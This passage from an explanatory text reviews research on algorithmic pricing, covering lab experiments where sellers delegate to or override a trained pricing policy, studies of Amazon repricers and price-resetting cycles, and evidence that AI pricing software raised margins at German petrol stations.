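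### Letting people decide whether to delegate

In a follow-up to Werner's experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) kept the same two-seller market and trained policy but let sellers decide whether to use the algorithm, a choice Werner had made for them. They divided 300 participants equally among three versions of the experiment. In the first, people set all the prices. In the second, sellers could hand over their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game. In the third, sellers could receive the algorithm's recommendations and override any of them. Everyone practised against the algorithm for 15 rounds beforehand, and those who could use it also saw what it had earned in Werner's experiment.

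On average, 53% of sellers delegated to the algorithm when they had to give up control, and 82% used it when they could override it. Both shares fell over the five games. In the first game, the average market price was 2.52 where sellers had no algorithm and 0.64 higher where they could delegate. By the last game, the average price without the algorithm had risen to 3.12, and prices were 0.40 lower where sellers could delegate and 0.90 lower where they could get recommendations. Access to the algorithm had made the market more competitive, even though the algorithm reliably keeps prices high when it competes against a copy of itself.

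Two sellers that both delegated always charged 4 and earned 120 each, exactly as in simulation. But in about half of the markets where delegation was possible, only one seller delegated:

| Seller's choice | Profit per round if the rival delegates | Profit per round if the rival sets its own prices |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 120.0 | 57.5 |
| Sets its own prices | 95.2 | 50.3 |

Delegating paid better on average whatever the rival did, but many sellers who delegated did poorly. In 44 of 127 mixed markets, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm, charged 1 during its punishment and waited for it to return to 4. Sellers who delegated earned only 21 per round in those markets, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets.

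The people who did this gave up profit, since the trick earns an average of 105 and cooperation earns 120. They had practised against the policy, and Normann and colleagues had told them that cooperating would earn more. The researchers conclude that many cared more about beating the other seller than about maximising their own profit. An opponent trained only to maximise its own profit would have learned to cooperate, and the policy would have scored perfectly against it. A builder can also train an opponent to maximise its profit lead over the other seller. One program in the 2017 pricing contest tried to do this with revenue. In this market, such an opponent gains a lead of 90 per round by undercutting every other round, and no lead by cooperating.

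Whole-number prices also protect the policy more than a real market would, because the smallest possible cut from 4 is a quarter of the price. If sellers could charge 3.99 and the policy responded in the same way, the undercutter would earn 239 in one round and 30 in the next. That averages about 135, more than the 120 from cooperating, so even a rival interested only in its own profit would exploit the policy. A builder who trains on a coarse list of prices should therefore search for weaknesses again, using the smallest price change the marketplace allows.

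Recommendations failed instead because people often didn't follow them. When the algorithm recommended 4, people followed it only 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game, and those who didn't follow it charged 2.2 less on average. Any such cut made the algorithm recommend 1 to its users in the next round. It would recommend 4 again only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, but people charged more than the recommended 1 between 32% and 43% of the time. Some may have been trying to bring prices back up. But if one seller charged 1 and the other 3, the algorithm recommended 1 again, so these attempts prolonged the price wars, one of which lasted 21 rounds.

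When both sellers had the recommendations, each earned 69 per round instead of the 120 they would have earned by following them. A shop whose managers can override its software should therefore record the overrides during the silent run and the small launch and add them to the simulator, so that it tests the policy it will use.

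## Prices in markets where sellers adopted algorithms

The controlled trials tested a few policies at a time. Market data cover thousands of sellers over months or years, long enough for competitors to react, but researchers often have to infer from prices which sellers were using pricing software.

### Finding software from its prices

For *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), Chen, Mislove and Wilson recorded offers for 1,641 best-selling Amazon products every 25 minutes for about four months in 2014 and 2015. They looked for sellers whose prices moved with the lowest price, the second-lowest price, or Amazon's own price. They classified a seller as algorithmic if it had changed a product's price at least 20 times and its prices had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those three.

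The study found 543 such sellers, which made up 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those that had changed any product's price at least 20 times. Among them, 426 followed the lowest price and 176 followed Amazon's, and some followed both.

The search could find only sellers that followed another seller's price. It would have missed a policy that learned mainly from its own sales, so it doesn't show that most pricing software was simple at the time. Chen and colleagues also had no list of actual software users to check their results against.

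For the appendix to *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff examined the settings screens of popular repricing tools for Amazon sellers. All let a seller undercut competitors by a fixed amount, and most could also return to a high price when competition pushed the price too low. One had an "AI Repricer", but Musolff judged that in practice its strategies amounted to undercutting or perhaps price matching.

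Calzolari and Hanspach catalogued 185 repricers from 130 firms. Suppliers claimed that 55% of the repricers used AI but only 27% were self-learning, and Calzolari and Hanspach could not verify either claim. Amazon's free repricer follows fixed rules. The catalogue has no sales data, so self-learning products could account for much more or much less than 27% of the prices that repricers set. It also leaves out software that large retailers build for themselves, including any pricing policies they train.

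### What happened after sellers switched on a repricer

Musolff obtained data from a repricing company, so he knew when its clients switched on the software. He compared each offer's price before and after that date, controlling for price changes that affected all offers on the same day. In the version published in *Management Science*, sellers that started using a repricer lowered their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

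The appendix shows how the drop grew over the first two months. These figures, converted from logarithms, compare 27,314 offers with their level three days before activation. Most sales go through the Buy Box, Amazon's featured offer.

| Days after activation | Seller's price | Buy Box price | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9% | +0.1% | +5.7 points |
| 5 | −8.8% | −1.4% | +9.9 points |
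| 15 | −11.9% | −4.5% | +11.3 points |
| 30 | −13.7% | −6.0% | +9.5 points |
| 60 | −15.4% | −9.1% | +9.1 points |

Sellers' prices had been steady in the two weeks before they activated the repricer, which makes it more likely that the repricer caused the drop. On the first day, the seller's price fell by 7% while the Buy Box price hardly moved. A rule that stops just below the cheapest competitor would not normally lower the market price by another 9% alone, so other sellers were probably cutting their prices too. A simulator that keeps rivals' prices fixed would reproduce the first day reasonably well but miss most of what followed.

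The extra time in the Buy Box may not have been worth the lower price. Before activation, these sellers held the Buy Box about 26% of the time, so a gain of 9 percentage points could mean about 35% more sales. But if a unit cost 80% of the old price, a 15% price cut would remove about three quarters of the profit on each sale. Total profit would fall by about two thirds, even with the extra sales.

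Musolff had sales and cost data for only 4,035 offers. Their prices fell less, by an amount that could be due to chance, and their sales and profits appear to have declined after sellers turned on the repricer. He warns that these sellers were unusual, since those who report their costs to a repricing company may also use more sophisticated strategies. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that repricers lowered prices than that they changed profits.

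### How a resetting cycle works

Resetting works much like the relentless cycling policy in the live marketplace trial, except that the price can jump back up well before it reaches cost.

Musolff's simulation has two sellers with identical products and no costs. Each turn, customers buy 20 − p units from the cheaper seller, where p is its price. A single owner of both shops would charge 10 and earn 100 per turn. Suppose the sellers take turns changing their prices, and one of them, the undercutter, always charges 1 less than the other. The other, the resetter, also undercuts by 1, but jumps to 16 whenever undercutting would take its price down to 4. The cycle goes like this:

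1. The resetter jumps to 16. The undercutter is still charging 5, so it makes all the sales and earns 75.
2. The undercutter's rule raises its price to 15, and it earns another 75.
3. The resetter charges 14 and earns 84.
4. The sellers keep undercutting each other, and the profit per turn rises to 100 at a price of 10, then falls again.
5. The undercutter reaches 5. The resetter would have to charge 4, so it jumps to 16 and the cycle starts again.

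Over the 12 turns of a cycle, the resetter earns an average of 38 per turn and the undercutter 50. The resetter earns less because it makes no sales on the turn when it raises its price. But two undercutters would push each other's prices down to zero and earn nothing, so a seller facing an undercutter still earns more by resetting. The average price on the way down is 10, the same as the monopoly price.

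Sellers lose fewer sales when they reset their prices to a higher level if they do it while few customers are shopping. The repricer Informed has a setting that raises the price during the hours with the fewest past sales, "in order to help drive prices up". SellerSnap's "Yo-Yo" rule can raise a price to its maximum for 20 minutes every three hours. Resetting prices in these ways doesn't require a learning algorithm. In the laboratory experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, the chat tool that helped participants write their rules suggested resetting to avoid price wars.

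### When resetting fails

The cycle depends on the undercutter's software being too simple to exploit the resetter. In the example, a rival that kept its price at 5 would make the resetter raise its price to 16 and keep it there. The rival would then earn 75 per turn instead of 50, and the resetter would sell nothing. An undercutting rule can't do this because it follows the resetter's price up, but training a policy against a frozen resetter could easily produce this strategy.

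A market where every seller resets does no better. Musolff proves that if two resetters choose their limits to maximise their own profit, they end up pricing at cost, as two undercutters do. In his model of the long run, sellers choose between the two strategies and meet in random pairs. If a share γ of them undercut and the rest reset, the average price is

average price = cost + 2γ(1 − γ) × (monopoly price − cost).

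The term 2γ(1 − γ) is the share of pairs that contain one seller of each type. It is largest, at one half, when the two types are equally common, so the average price across all pairs is at most halfway from cost to the monopoly price.

Resetting also works less well in crowded markets, where two or more undercutters will keep responding to each other's low prices rather than follow a resetter that sharply raises its price. Resetting requires customers who switch quickly. On Amazon, a competitor's 1% price cut can reduce a seller's demand by more than half, so being undercut is very costly. When customers care more about differences between the products, as in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, a seller may do better by keeping its price high and letting its rival charge slightly less.

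### Did competitors follow the resets?

In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted resetting. The appendix gives this timetable for the smaller markets, again converted from logarithms:

| Days after resetting began | Resetter's highest price of the day | Competitors' highest price of the day | Buy Box price |
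|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +13.3% | −1.1% | 0.0% |
| 30 | +15.6% | +0.4% | +3.1% |
| 60 | +18.2% | +3.5% | +4.6% |
| 90 | +19.8% | +8.1% | +8.4% |

A test that ended after a month would have missed nearly all of the change in competitors' highest prices. The delay is a little surprising, because an undercutting rule should follow a price rise within minutes. Competitors may also have changed their settings or software during those months, but the price data don't show whether they did. Some of the increase may have had another cause, because the lowest market price had already risen by about 2% in the two months before resetting began. When Musolff included crowded markets, the effects on competitors and market prices were weaker and less clear, as the model predicts.

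If the 11.4% rise followed the 9.67% drop in the same market, the price would end up almost exactly where it started. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different groups of offers, but it suggests that a study ending after sellers adopted repricers and before any began resetting could make the outcome for customers look too favourable.

Price cycles were rare in Musolff's data, even though he studied products with at least one seller using a repricer. His program counted a cycle only if it had at least seven steps and belonged to a run of at least four cycles. By that definition, exactly one offer for a product was cycling 1.49% of the time. When at least one offer was cycling, there was a 35% chance that a second was too. The definition misses some real cycles, for example when a delay at Amazon makes a price skip a step.

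### Petrol stations in Germany

The best market evidence on pricing software that may learn comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, so software can easily monitor competitors. Suppliers began selling AI pricing software widely in 2017. According to the suppliers' promotional material, the software trains on past prices, costs and sales, then keeps learning from new results.

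Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. They didn't know which stations had bought software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Two of the authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the four signs they used in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*:

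- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather.

For each sign, Assad and colleagues used a statistical test to find the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They classified a station as an adopter if those weeks fell within four weeks of each other for at least two signs. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming widely available. That timing makes the classification more believable, although a new manager could also have led a station to change prices more often.

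A new manager could also raise margins without any software. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether each station would adopt software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. They used this share because head office may help pay for the software, whatever is happening at a particular station. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate could still be wrong if head offices changed other parts of their pricing at the same time.

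### Margins rose only when every station adopted

Margins did not rise at adopting stations with no local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov report a rise of almost 40% in that case, compared with areas where no station adopted. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a summary of a later talk by Ershov, reports 30%.

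This pattern fits weaker competition much better than it fits improved forecasts of demand or wholesale costs, which should also have helped stations without competitors. The large gains appeared only where competitors had also adopted the software, which matters to a seller considering it.

The evidence on timing comes from an earlier draft of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021). In areas with two stations, margins began to rise about a year after both had adopted and ended up an average of 3.2 cents per litre higher, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters, so its exact figures shouldn't be mixed with the later ones. Its data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017.

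The researchers interpret the delay as a sign that the software was learning not to compete. If so, it learned from far fewer price changes than the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues, since even a station that changes its price ten times a day makes only 3,650 changes a year. The software could have learned from many stations at once or started with a policy trained on past data. Station owners or suppliers could also have caused the delay by gradually changing the software's settings.

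When both stations in an area had adopted algorithms, each became more likely to respond immediately to the other's price cuts, but not to its price rises. This is consistent with stations punishing each other for undercutting. Faster responses alone are weak evidence of this, because response speed was one of the signs used to identify adopters. The difference between cuts and rises is more informative, since identifying adopters by their fast responses doesn't by itself explain it. But an automatic promise to match lower prices would produce the same difference, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. The data also include no forced price cut, so they can't show whether the responses made undercutting unprofitable.

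The petrol results seem to conflict with those of Normann and colleagues, who found that access to an algorithm eventually lowered prices, partly because people overrode it or exploited rivals that used it. Petrol software suppliers say most of their customers let the software set prices without intervening. If so, the petrol stations were more like the laboratory markets in which both sellers delegated pricing to the algorithm, where prices reached the monopoly level.

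### Which program was setting the prices?

None of these results can be attributed to a particular kind of learned policy. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) write in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. Harrington (2024) writes that German petrol stations widely adopted software from the supplier a2i Systems, but the margin estimates don't show which stations used it.

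If neighbouring stations used the same program, their results resemble self-play, and the supplier might even have used information from both stations. The same rise in margins between stations using different programs would be closer to a cross-play result, and stronger evidence that learned policies can keep prices high against unfamiliar software.

The data also don't show how the programs were trained. Calzolari and Hanspach note that suppliers often train self-learning repricers partly in virtual markets before using them in real ones, but they don't say which suppliers do so or what rivals those virtual markets contain. Musolff's data are better in one respect, because he knew when sellers activated the software and could inspect its settings. But he studied rules that sellers had chosen from a menu. His results help a builder create realistic simulated rivals, but are much less useful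 for predicting what a policy trained against those rivals would earn.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) combines simulated Q-learners with data on real prices, an index of algorithm use, and estimates of how much effort customers need to compare offers. Algorithm use was less associated with high prices where comparing offers took more effort. One possible reason is that software that also bids for advertising learns to bid less, which lowers sellers' costs and leaves room for lower prices. Results from price-only markets therefore may not apply to a policy that controls both prices and advertising. Like the earlier market evidence, this study has a gap, because its index of algorithm use can't identify the policy behind each price.

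Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether neighbouring stations use the same program. They also suggest that authorities test suspect algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. An authority with access to the software could run a deviation test on a program that real sellers use.
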